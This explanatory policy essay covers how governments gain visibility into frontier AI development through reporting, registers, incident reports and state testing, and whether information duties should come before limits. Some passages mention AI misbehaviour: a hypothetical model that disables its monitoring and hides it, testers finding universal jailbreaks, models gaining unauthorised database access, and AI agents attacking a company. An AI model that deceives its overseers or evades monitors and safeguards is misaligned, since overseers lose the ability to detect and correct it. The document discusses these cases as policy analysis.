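# Reporting, registration and testing capacity as groundwork for later AI regulation

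## What it means for a government to see AI development

Visibility infrastructure refers to the arrangements through which a government learns what AI developers are building, how they use it and what goes wrong. It has four parts: reports that developers publish or file, registers of AI models and the computing power behind them, incident reports, and government teams that run their own tests on models. None of these restricts what a company may build. Supporters argue that governments will need the information whatever limits they later set, even if they set none.

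The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To train one, a developer uses computers to process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs become useful. Further training sharpens particular skills or teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff. Few organisations can pay that, so almost nobody outside the companies can repeat the work to check it.

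### Why the companies know more

A developer decides how large a model to train and on what data, sees which safety problems arise during development, and then sees how the model performs on internal tests. Most of this information stays inside the company, as Bengio and colleagues note. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since data and methods are commercially valuable to rivals and some details would help attackers, but secrecy also lets them decide how much governments know. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute paper on how the British government could track the technology, includes this example.

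Governments know least about models that a company uses but has not released. Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by employees does not get this outside scrutiny. It may also have fewer safeguards. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and some internal systems can read private code or start training runs. Companies occasionally disclose information about internal use voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, has reported that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of development, and that the preview version made them on average four times as productive. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite both disclosures in *What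 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Legal powers alone do not solve a regulator's information problem, because an official who can demand documents still has to know which company to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which the facts that would bring a company under a law, such as how much computing it used, are often known only to the company.

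### The four instruments

Governments already collect this sort of information in other fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws a comparison with inflation statistics, which combine thousands of prices into one figure that policymakers use to guide their decisions. The data on AI is messier and a few companies hold most of it, so a government needs more than one way to obtain it.

Developer reporting requires a company to document what it has built and how it manages the dangers. Under American state law, a developer publishes a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. With each new model, it also publishes a transparency report that describes the model's uses and limits and summarises the developer's risk assessments. It sends a state office confidential summaries about models in use inside the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No.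 53* (2025) limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. The developer writes all of these documents itself, so readers depend on its candour and on the penalties for lying.

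A government register can list AI companies, the models they are training, or the data centres and computing power available to them, which are different kinds of information. New York opened a registration portal that covers companies, specifically large developers, on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed something broader. It urged the British government to collect figures on the use of computing power and to ask the leading laboratories for notice when they begin large training runs.

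Incident reporting lets an agency learn of failures soon after they happen. Aviation and medicine have long had such systems. The American state laws require a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" to report it within a fixed number of hours or days. Many safety specialists also want reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because there are more of them to learn from. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) includes near misses in the information worth collecting after a model's release.

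A state has testing capacity when its officials have the skill, computers and access to test a model themselves. Of the four instruments, only testing can reveal something the developer did not know. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. New York has now added a centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing from donations and capital.

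### Duties to inform and limits on building

An information duty requires a company to disclose something, while a substantive restriction limits what it may train, use or release. A rule is usually an information duty if the developer may go ahead once it has filed everything truthfully and on time, however stern the wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from building or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Although worded as a ban, this is an information duty, because a developer can comply by filing a form and paying a share of the office's costs. A power to switch off a model that is running out of control would be a substantive restriction. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that Governor Kathy Hochul was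 considering adding such "kill switches" to the law.

A mandatory audit can simply provide information or also restrict developers, depending on the standard the auditor applies. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The amended act has no such duty, but an Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 does. If the auditor applies the company's own framework, the audit shows whether the company did what it promised, and the company remains free to change its promises. If legislators set the standard, such as a minimum level of security against theft of model weights, a company that fails must change how it works, so the audit becomes a restriction checked by private inspectors.

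Even the plainer disclosure laws do a little of this. In both California and New York, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. A company that pledges to hold back a dangerous model and then releases it has broken the law, even though it set the limit itself. It can change the limit if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. "Information laws" is a fair name for such laws, and their backers see them partly as preparation for later regulation. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that the act "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action".

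### One model, from training to incident

Suppose that in February 2027 a company with several billion dollars in annual revenue starts training a new model. The company operates in California and New York, has built large models before, and has registered on time. Both states' laws are in force.

Whether the laws apply depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. The threshold in both states is 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass it after about 29 days. The count also includes later training. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. Legislators like this measure because a company can calculate it before anybody knows what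 the model will be able to do. A company counts as a frontier developer from the moment it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. "Large" frontier developers, which have heavier duties, also have revenues above $500 million.

At the start of training, the government would learn very little. New York's register gives officials the company's name, addresses, principal owners and three contacts. The statute does not require companies to disclose individual models or training runs, although the state office may ask for more on its form. California has no register. Officials would know in February that a large training run was under way if companies had to register such runs, and they might have guessed earlier from the hardware if companies had to register computing power.

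By May the company's own engineers are using the model to write code and design experiments. Both states' laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so this internal use does not require a transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An attentive official would learn from the summary which dangers the company had considered and what it had concluded, but the company would keep the underlying test data. The state might also not learn of changes to the model since the assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily,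 so that by March it can do things the assessment did not cover. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose much more specific facts, such as how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

In July the company tests the model for release. Its staff check whether it can help with weapons or break into computer systems, and they keep the full results. Officials could check for themselves only if the company let state testers in. The company could decline, because the British and American institutes work through voluntary agreements with the leading developers, as Stein and colleagues describe. Charnock and colleagues recount a case in which companies cooperated. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Government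 testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

The company releases the model in September and publishes the transparency report with it. The report covers the model's intended uses, the restrictions that apply, a summary of the company's risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the redactions, explains them as far as it safely can, and keeps the full text for five years. Outsiders can now start checking some of the report's claims against the product. The report does not cover what happens after release, such as which hospitals or banks come to rely on the model. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments ask for this information separately,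 for instance through figures on use by industry and region.

Then, in November, the engineers discover that a copy of the model running inside the company has been disabling a monitoring program and hiding this. This could be a critical safety incident. Both laws cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company has to judge whether it does. If so, it must report the incident to New York within 72 hours of reaching that view or having good reason to. California allows 15 days from when the company discovers the incident. If people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the company has only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. Infobae notes that in New York this alert does not replace the 72-hour report to the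 state. The state report contains the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

If thieves had copied the model's weights instead and nobody had been hurt, the company would probably have had nothing to report under either statute, even though most people would call the theft a serious near miss. Both statutes count theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

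### Why the arrival date matters

Nobody knows the arrival date, the year in which somebody first builds AI able to transform the economy or create catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

People who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive tend to favour different policies. Someone who expects it in 2028 has reason to want strong rules at once, such as licences, limits on training and emergency powers, even if they are crude. Good evidence might arrive after the damage, and ordinary legislation might take too long. Someone who expects it in 2050 has reason to prefer funding research and waiting, because rules written around today's systems would cost companies money for decades and might well miss the danger when it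 came. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. The link between dates and policies is loose, though. Someone who expects powerful AI much later may want restrictions because of harms already happening, and someone who expects it very soon may doubt that any government can regulate it in time.

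People who expect advanced AI soon and people who expect it much later could probably both accept registers, reports and testing teams. These measures might give warning if it arrives soon, and would build up records and trained staff if it arrives later. The question here is whether they are good policy in either case.

There are three main views on whether governments should start by building visibility into AI development. One camp says they should, because governments that measure AI continuously can regulate it faster and with less guesswork. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made this argument early. A second camp thinks visibility is too little without the power to act, because officials could see a dangerous model coming and be unable to stop it. The third regards mandatory reporting as premature or harmful, because it burdens developers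 before anyone has shown what use the reports are. Its supporters would prefer something like the "minimally burdensome national standard" in President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

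## The case for building visibility before setting limits

People who want to build visibility first think governments should set up ways to gather information about AI before deciding what to restrict. Most of them do not oppose limits on AI, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and what the eventual rules should be.

### What the early proposals asked for

When Whittlestone and Clark wrote in 2021, facial recognition and deepfakes had recently taken governments by surprise. Both grew out of research that was well over a decade old, so officials could have prepared much earlier if they had followed it.

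Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI themselves. Officials would test products already on the market for bias and for robustness, meaning whether a system still works in unfamiliar conditions. They would count research papers and track scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use, to see which capabilities were advancing. They would also record who held the computing power, data and skilled people that AI development needs. One model was a 2019 audit by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. NIST's audit was periodic, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously.

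Whittlestone and Clark left open whether a new department or a team inside an existing agency should do the work. In either case, the government would set the questions and keep the core data, and universities or firms could do some of the work under contract. Some public servants would then learn to analyse AI and could advise colleagues elsewhere. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilots, each tied to a clear policy need, because they saw a risk that a government would set up a measurement body whose findings never reached the people making decisions.

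Their proposal asked much less of companies than today's laws do. Officials would have seen only what an ordinary customer could see, which excluded models used only internally. The pair predicted that if governments did nothing, new deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose 24 authors include Whittlestone, went further. It argued that regulating the most capable models takes three things: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. The authors thought governments could work on standards and consider increasing visibility straight away, but should require licences only for the riskiest activities, when evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches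 looked inadequate. They did not think reporting was enough by itself. They doubted that self-regulation would suffice, and considered giving a regulator power to fine companies or bar them from the market.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a purer version of the information-first approach. Developers of models above a threshold would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The law need not impose any other substantive requirement for now. But deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so a developer that refused to file would have no legal market for its model. Like New York's filing rule, this is still an information duty. Cuéllar and O'Reilly later collaborated on *AI Model Registries* (2024), a fuller framework for national databases of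 this kind.

### Why the information should come first

Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulators who do not understand an industry may aim at the wrong targets, choose measures that do not work, or cause unforeseen harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how easily a definition can leave out capable models. It described the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, noted in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, beat a 70-billion-parameter predecessor on a number of benchmarks.

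Reporting laws also need thresholds, which can become outdated in the same way. But if the threshold is too low, a reporting law only gives a company some extra paperwork, while a licensing law can keep a harmless product off the market. If the threshold is too high, neither kind of law covers the dangerous models that fall below it.

Evidence also takes time to gather, and officials cannot always recover it later. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measuring something once from monitoring it over time. To learn whether AI tools for attacking computers are improving faster than tools for defending them, officials need comparable figures from several dates. If they start collecting figures only when the danger is obvious, they may have no earlier ones for comparison.

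Governments could also start on visibility sooner than on most other rules. Toner and Fist reached this view in 2023, after workshops held that summer by two think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. They called measures to improve the government's view of frontier AI "promising and shovel-ready". They thought prescribed security practices, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities and training licences would be much harder to write into regulation. Companies had no mature best practices for officials to copy, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden might push developers to build systems that escaped the rules. Toner and Fist suggested that developers first report which capability tests they were running, and that regulators turn these into requirements over time.

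The two authors drew these conclusions themselves and did not claim to speak for the workshops' participants. Their comparison has weakened since 2023 because Illinois lawmakers have judged audits ready enough to require.

### Keeping the option to restrict

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A government that collects reports this year can still introduce licences next year, drop the idea, or restrict something nobody had thought of. If it writes licensing rules now, it can repeal them later in principle, but that will be harder once companies have organised their work around them and an agency has hired people to run them. Anderljung and colleagues call this danger ossification. Collecting information while waiting therefore looks better than either restricting or waiting without it. This holds only if the findings could change what the government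 does and arrive while the change can still help.

NTIA applied this reasoning to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions permanently. A ban would also have limited the evidence available, since researchers learn about these models by working with them. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. For each risk, officials would keep a set of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a list of possible responses, which could include limits on publishing weights.

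Waiting is also especially dangerous with open weights, because a government cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. If closed models become able to help design a biological weapon, and open models usually follow ten months later, officials have ten months to decide whether to restrict publication. An agency that takes two years to act would be too late for a restriction to do much. NTIA conceded that the federal government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

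Supporters of building visibility first value staff and contacts as well as data. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without expertise comes to depend on the companies it oversees, which makes it easier for those companies to capture. Toner and Fist hoped that an office set up to run a register would be a "seed crystal" for wider regulatory skill. On this view, a government that already knows whom to call and how to read a test result can write in months a rule that would otherwise take years.

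Governments sometimes act without this preparation. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos further, apparently because it feared the model's hacking abilities and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Supporters of visibility can fairly cite this as the improvisation that Whittlestone and Clark expected. But the White House already knew about Mythos, because Anthropic had announced it. Reports and government testers would have helped officials judge how dangerous the model was, but would not have given them the legal power to restrict it.

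### "Trust but verify" in California

California adopted the argument after a fight over a stronger bill. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which used a training cost of $100 million as its threshold, and asked three scholars to help develop a better approach. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which backed no particular bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what companies know about their own technology, and outsiders should be able to check what the companies claim.

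They recommended public disclosure, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful events. They regarded these as "evidence-generating" policies and a response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. A state that cannot tell whether it is too early or too late to act can at least make sure it knows more next year. They found incident reporting an appealing starting point because it can be introduced without other requirements, and a company has to do the work of reporting only when something has gone wrong.

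The argument for the "verify" half is largely historical. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Energy companies publicly cast doubt on forecasts of global warming while their own private forecasts were accurate. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a government should not depend on a company's own account of its risks, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

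The tobacco case also shows that evidence can lead to little action. In the 1950s, independent researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, but the first American regulation came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is insufficient.

Another of their examples arguably supports setting limits early. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues use it to argue that the chance to make a technology safe does not last, since the internet's weaknesses remained and grew harder to fix as it became commercial. But researchers had identified those weaknesses long before the worm. Policymakers already had the information and did not require structural repairs.

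Within months of the report, California had passed SB 53. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, returned to the evidence dilemma. By then, some previously hypothetical risks had materialised. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter". It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

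California has already begun to add to its disclosure law. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In November he released a report on how the state could strengthen its oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). Disclosure came first and stronger checks are following, as the theory predicts, but it is much less clear that the disclosures caused the stronger checks. Jefferson Public Radio links the new interest in evaluators to high-profile attacks by AI agents during tests, and to a consensus on pre-release testing that had been growing for several years.

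### Agreement among people who disagree about risk

Bommasani and colleagues observe that experts reading the same evidence place the most serious dangers anywhere from months to decades away. These experts can all support gathering more information without changing their minds. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether governments should ever deliberately slow AI development, so in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they look for policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks they fear prove unlikely. Transparency and state capacity come first on their list.

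Some support for this approach comes from people close to the Trump administration. *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, by Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power over a general-purpose technology. But Ball also thinks a hands-off approach is unlikely to work, and wants private organisations to do much of the checking of safety claims. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, wants much stronger federal law. After the 2026 midterm elections, he saw signs of possible supermajorities in Congress for compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

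These people do not fully agree. Ball relies on private verifiers, whereas Whittlestone and Clark wanted the skills inside government. Wiblin lists "kill switches" among the measures that might win a supermajority, so visibility may not be the only thing people agree on.

Some of the same people worked on several of the expert proposals, which makes the consensus look broader than it is. Cuéllar co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, co-led the California report and helped write Carnegie's 2026 report. Fist contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, summarised the CSET workshops and co-wrote the low-regret list. Some contributors have also worked at AI companies. Clark was at Anthropic in 2021, *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. These connections don't make the argument wrong, but seven or eight documents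 from an overlapping group of people are weaker evidence than the same number written independently.

### What the argument assumes about the world

How much a society should give up to avoid a badly judged rule is partly a question of values. Most of the other premises in the case for building visibility before setting limits are empirical, and the case fails if enough of them are false.

The instruments have to give officials information that bears on a decision. The White House would have learned nothing about Mythos from a register containing a company's address and owners. Officials also need the information in time, so an agency must hire people, receive reports and learn to check them before the arrival date, preferably within NTIA's runway. Finally, the arrangements have to last, because a monitoring record loses most of its value if a new government closes the office after two years,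 or if developers change their methods so that the important models fall below the threshold.

Preserving the option to regulate later is worthwhile only if it costs little. Bommasani and colleagues argue that sharing the required information should be inexpensive because companies already produce much of it for their own use. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measured costs, and it leaves out what the government spends on reading the reports.

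Somebody also has to act on what the reports show. If no finding would ever change policy, the option to restrict has no value, however good the data. NTIA's plan does the most to address this problem, since officials would choose thresholds and possible responses in advance. They would still need the legal power to respond when a model crossed a threshold.

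## The case that visibility without power to act is too little

The second camp thinks the legal power to respond to reports is too important to leave for later legislation.

Two organisations have made this case at length, with different aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, wants companies to keep building frontier models under federal safety standards. It published a short critique of California's SB 53, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, in November 2025 and set out an alternative in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of its researchers, asks what governments would need if they decided to stop frontier development altogether.

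ARI and Barnett both accept most of what the first camp wants. ARI calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency". Barnett thinks governments should at a minimum make companies report model capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The two camps mostly disagree about whether governments can safely get the information now and the authority to act on it later.

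### Companies that set their own standards

ARI points out that developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, so a company could legally write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law also has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does not itself require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use.

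A year later, Representative Sara Jacobs made the same complaint, that "the companies write their own rules", while announcing a federal bill with two colleagues, one of them a Republican. The bill would combine incident reporting with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

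ARI's own plan would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. The plan uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, but replaces their revenue test with a requirement that the company spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself. ARI wants officials both to test models and to inspect companies, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Officials could learn from tests that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, and from inspections that the company never ran its own tests.

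Toner and Fist wanted regulators to turn companies' own reported tests into requirements over time, and ARI's plan partly works this way. After the first round of filings, the regulator would revise its standards using companies' published commitments and research, among other evidence. But one statute would give the regulator both the information and the authority, so it would not have to go back to Congress for the authority. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which partly addresses the worry that the rules would become hard to change.

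Whether that difference matters depends on the legislature. ARI argues that changing a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement that it should change. It accepts that California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, could probably update SB 53 when necessary. New York's regulator can consider extra reporting requirements without a new statute, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. ARI's objection is therefore much stronger against copying SB 53 into federal law than against keeping it as a California law. Nobody can yet measure how much harm the missing standards do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' practices or risks.

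### Reports that arrive too late

Barnett worries most about steps that nobody can undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch some very large data centres, but once a model exists, preventing people from using it may require watching every small cluster that can run it.

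Deleting the model would not be enough. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted, so he wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains such a model.

Today's state laws are badly timed for this, because officials would normally see both the transparency report and the summaries of internal risk assessments after much of the training was over. Notice before a large training run would come early enough, but nobody knows at that point exactly what the model will be able to do.

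Barnett accepts that there are no clear "points of no return", and concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for a signal that may come too late. This is sensible if the early measures impose little burden. But the same reasoning would have supported acting five years ago, and it doesn't establish how early governments need to act.

Incidents can unfold much faster than training. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes one that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A report filed under New York's 72-hour deadline could have reached the state days after the danger had passed. Pistillo and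 colleagues also consider a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 human reviews a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear, although they accept that staff could plausibly work faster in an emergency.

To deal with fast-moving dangers, ARI would let named senior officials order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would grant a similar power, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

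Supporters of starting with visibility reply, with good reason, that officials use authority badly when they lack information. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Bommasani and colleagues argue that a clear view of a developer's conduct helps a government direct its limited enforcement resources. Somebody in government must also know that there is an emergency before issuing an emergency order. Pistillo and colleagues say policymakers cannot "intervene in processes to which they are not privy", and they want companies to report how long their staff take to review and fix problems. If that time suddenly lengthened, officials would have a warning that the company was losing control of its systems.

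This reply shows that emergency powers need good reporting, but not that the reporting must come years earlier, since a legislature can pass both in one bill. ARI proposes such a combined bill, which would require companies to report quarterly on how far AI systems are automating their research and to give notice of any material change within four business days.

### Whether weak laws use up the will for strong ones

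A disclosure law might also make stronger rules less likely. Legislators could tell voters that they had already dealt with AI, and companies could point to the existing law whenever someone proposed a stronger one. Disclosure laws are tempting because they are easy to pass. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes scholarship arguing that such requirements may be inexpensive to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on.

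Some experimental evidence supports this sort of displacement. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A disclosure law covers every large developer, so it might have the same effect. But the experiments tested voluntary programmes, and people may well see a law as the start of regulation rather than a substitute for it.

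New York is the closest thing to a real case in AI. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In November ARI held it up as an improvement on California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed that autumn. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that by December Governor Hochul wanted to adopt California's approach, and that AI companies had been suggesting that the bill mirror SB 53 more closely. She reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's or to veto the bill. The resulting compromise used much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier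 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the compromise dropped the ban on deployment.

SB 53 gave Hochul and the companies a ready-made weaker text, but New York might not have kept its ban without it. Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, when no state had a frontier disclosure law that could have replaced it. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 does too little about catastrophic risk, but notes that California's political process had already rejected SB 1047's deployment prohibitions and mandatory audits. If politicians in both states were unwilling to restrict developers anyway, the disclosure laws resulted from that reluctance rather than causing it.

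AI companies have predicted the opposite. They opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. OpenAI compared it to California's 1970 environmental quality act, which looked like a simple requirement but led to long legal battles over public projects. Yet a few months later, AI companies were recommending SB 53 to New York. Perhaps they preferred the weakest option each time.

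Demand for limits continued after the two states acted. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and require federal approval before deployment, although the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked that month for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But much of the new interest followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face that summer, so little of it can be credited to the disclosure laws. There is so far no clear example in AI of legislators restricting anything because of developers' filings, and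 New York is the only plausible example of a disclosure law hindering a restriction.

A federal disclosure law could block stronger rules much more directly, through preemption. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft package from which the FRONTIER Act came would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. ARI's plan and Jacobs's bill would both let states go further than the federal minimum. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to override only less stringent state laws. Legislators can avoid blocking stronger state rules by drafting the law carefully, whatever the public mood.

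### Building the means of restraint

A government might have the will and the legal authority to stop AI development and still be unable to do it. Barnett writes that stopping would involve governments banning training above a compute threshold, moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking new chips from the factory onwards, restricting research that would make the threshold useless, and letting rival countries verify all this. Company reports would help very little with most of these steps, because a government has to find chips before it can shut them down.

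Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. These include the training of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now. At the fastest, it would take about 1.7 × 10^24, far below the threshold in the American state laws. He classes the spread of chips to unknown owners as only difficult to reverse, along with public dependence on AI, which would make any pause more painful.

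The first steps Barnett recommends stop well short of a halt. He wants governments to find existing stockpiles of chips and require new ones to carry a location device that cannot be switched off. He also wants them to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and to fund research into how to tell training apart from other computing. Small buyers would mostly rent chips through the cloud instead of owning them. The search for stockpiles resembles the registers of computing power that the first camp already supports, but controls on sales and exports are real restrictions. Barnett expects the costs today to be relatively small, though they might not seem small to a university that could no longer buy its own chips.

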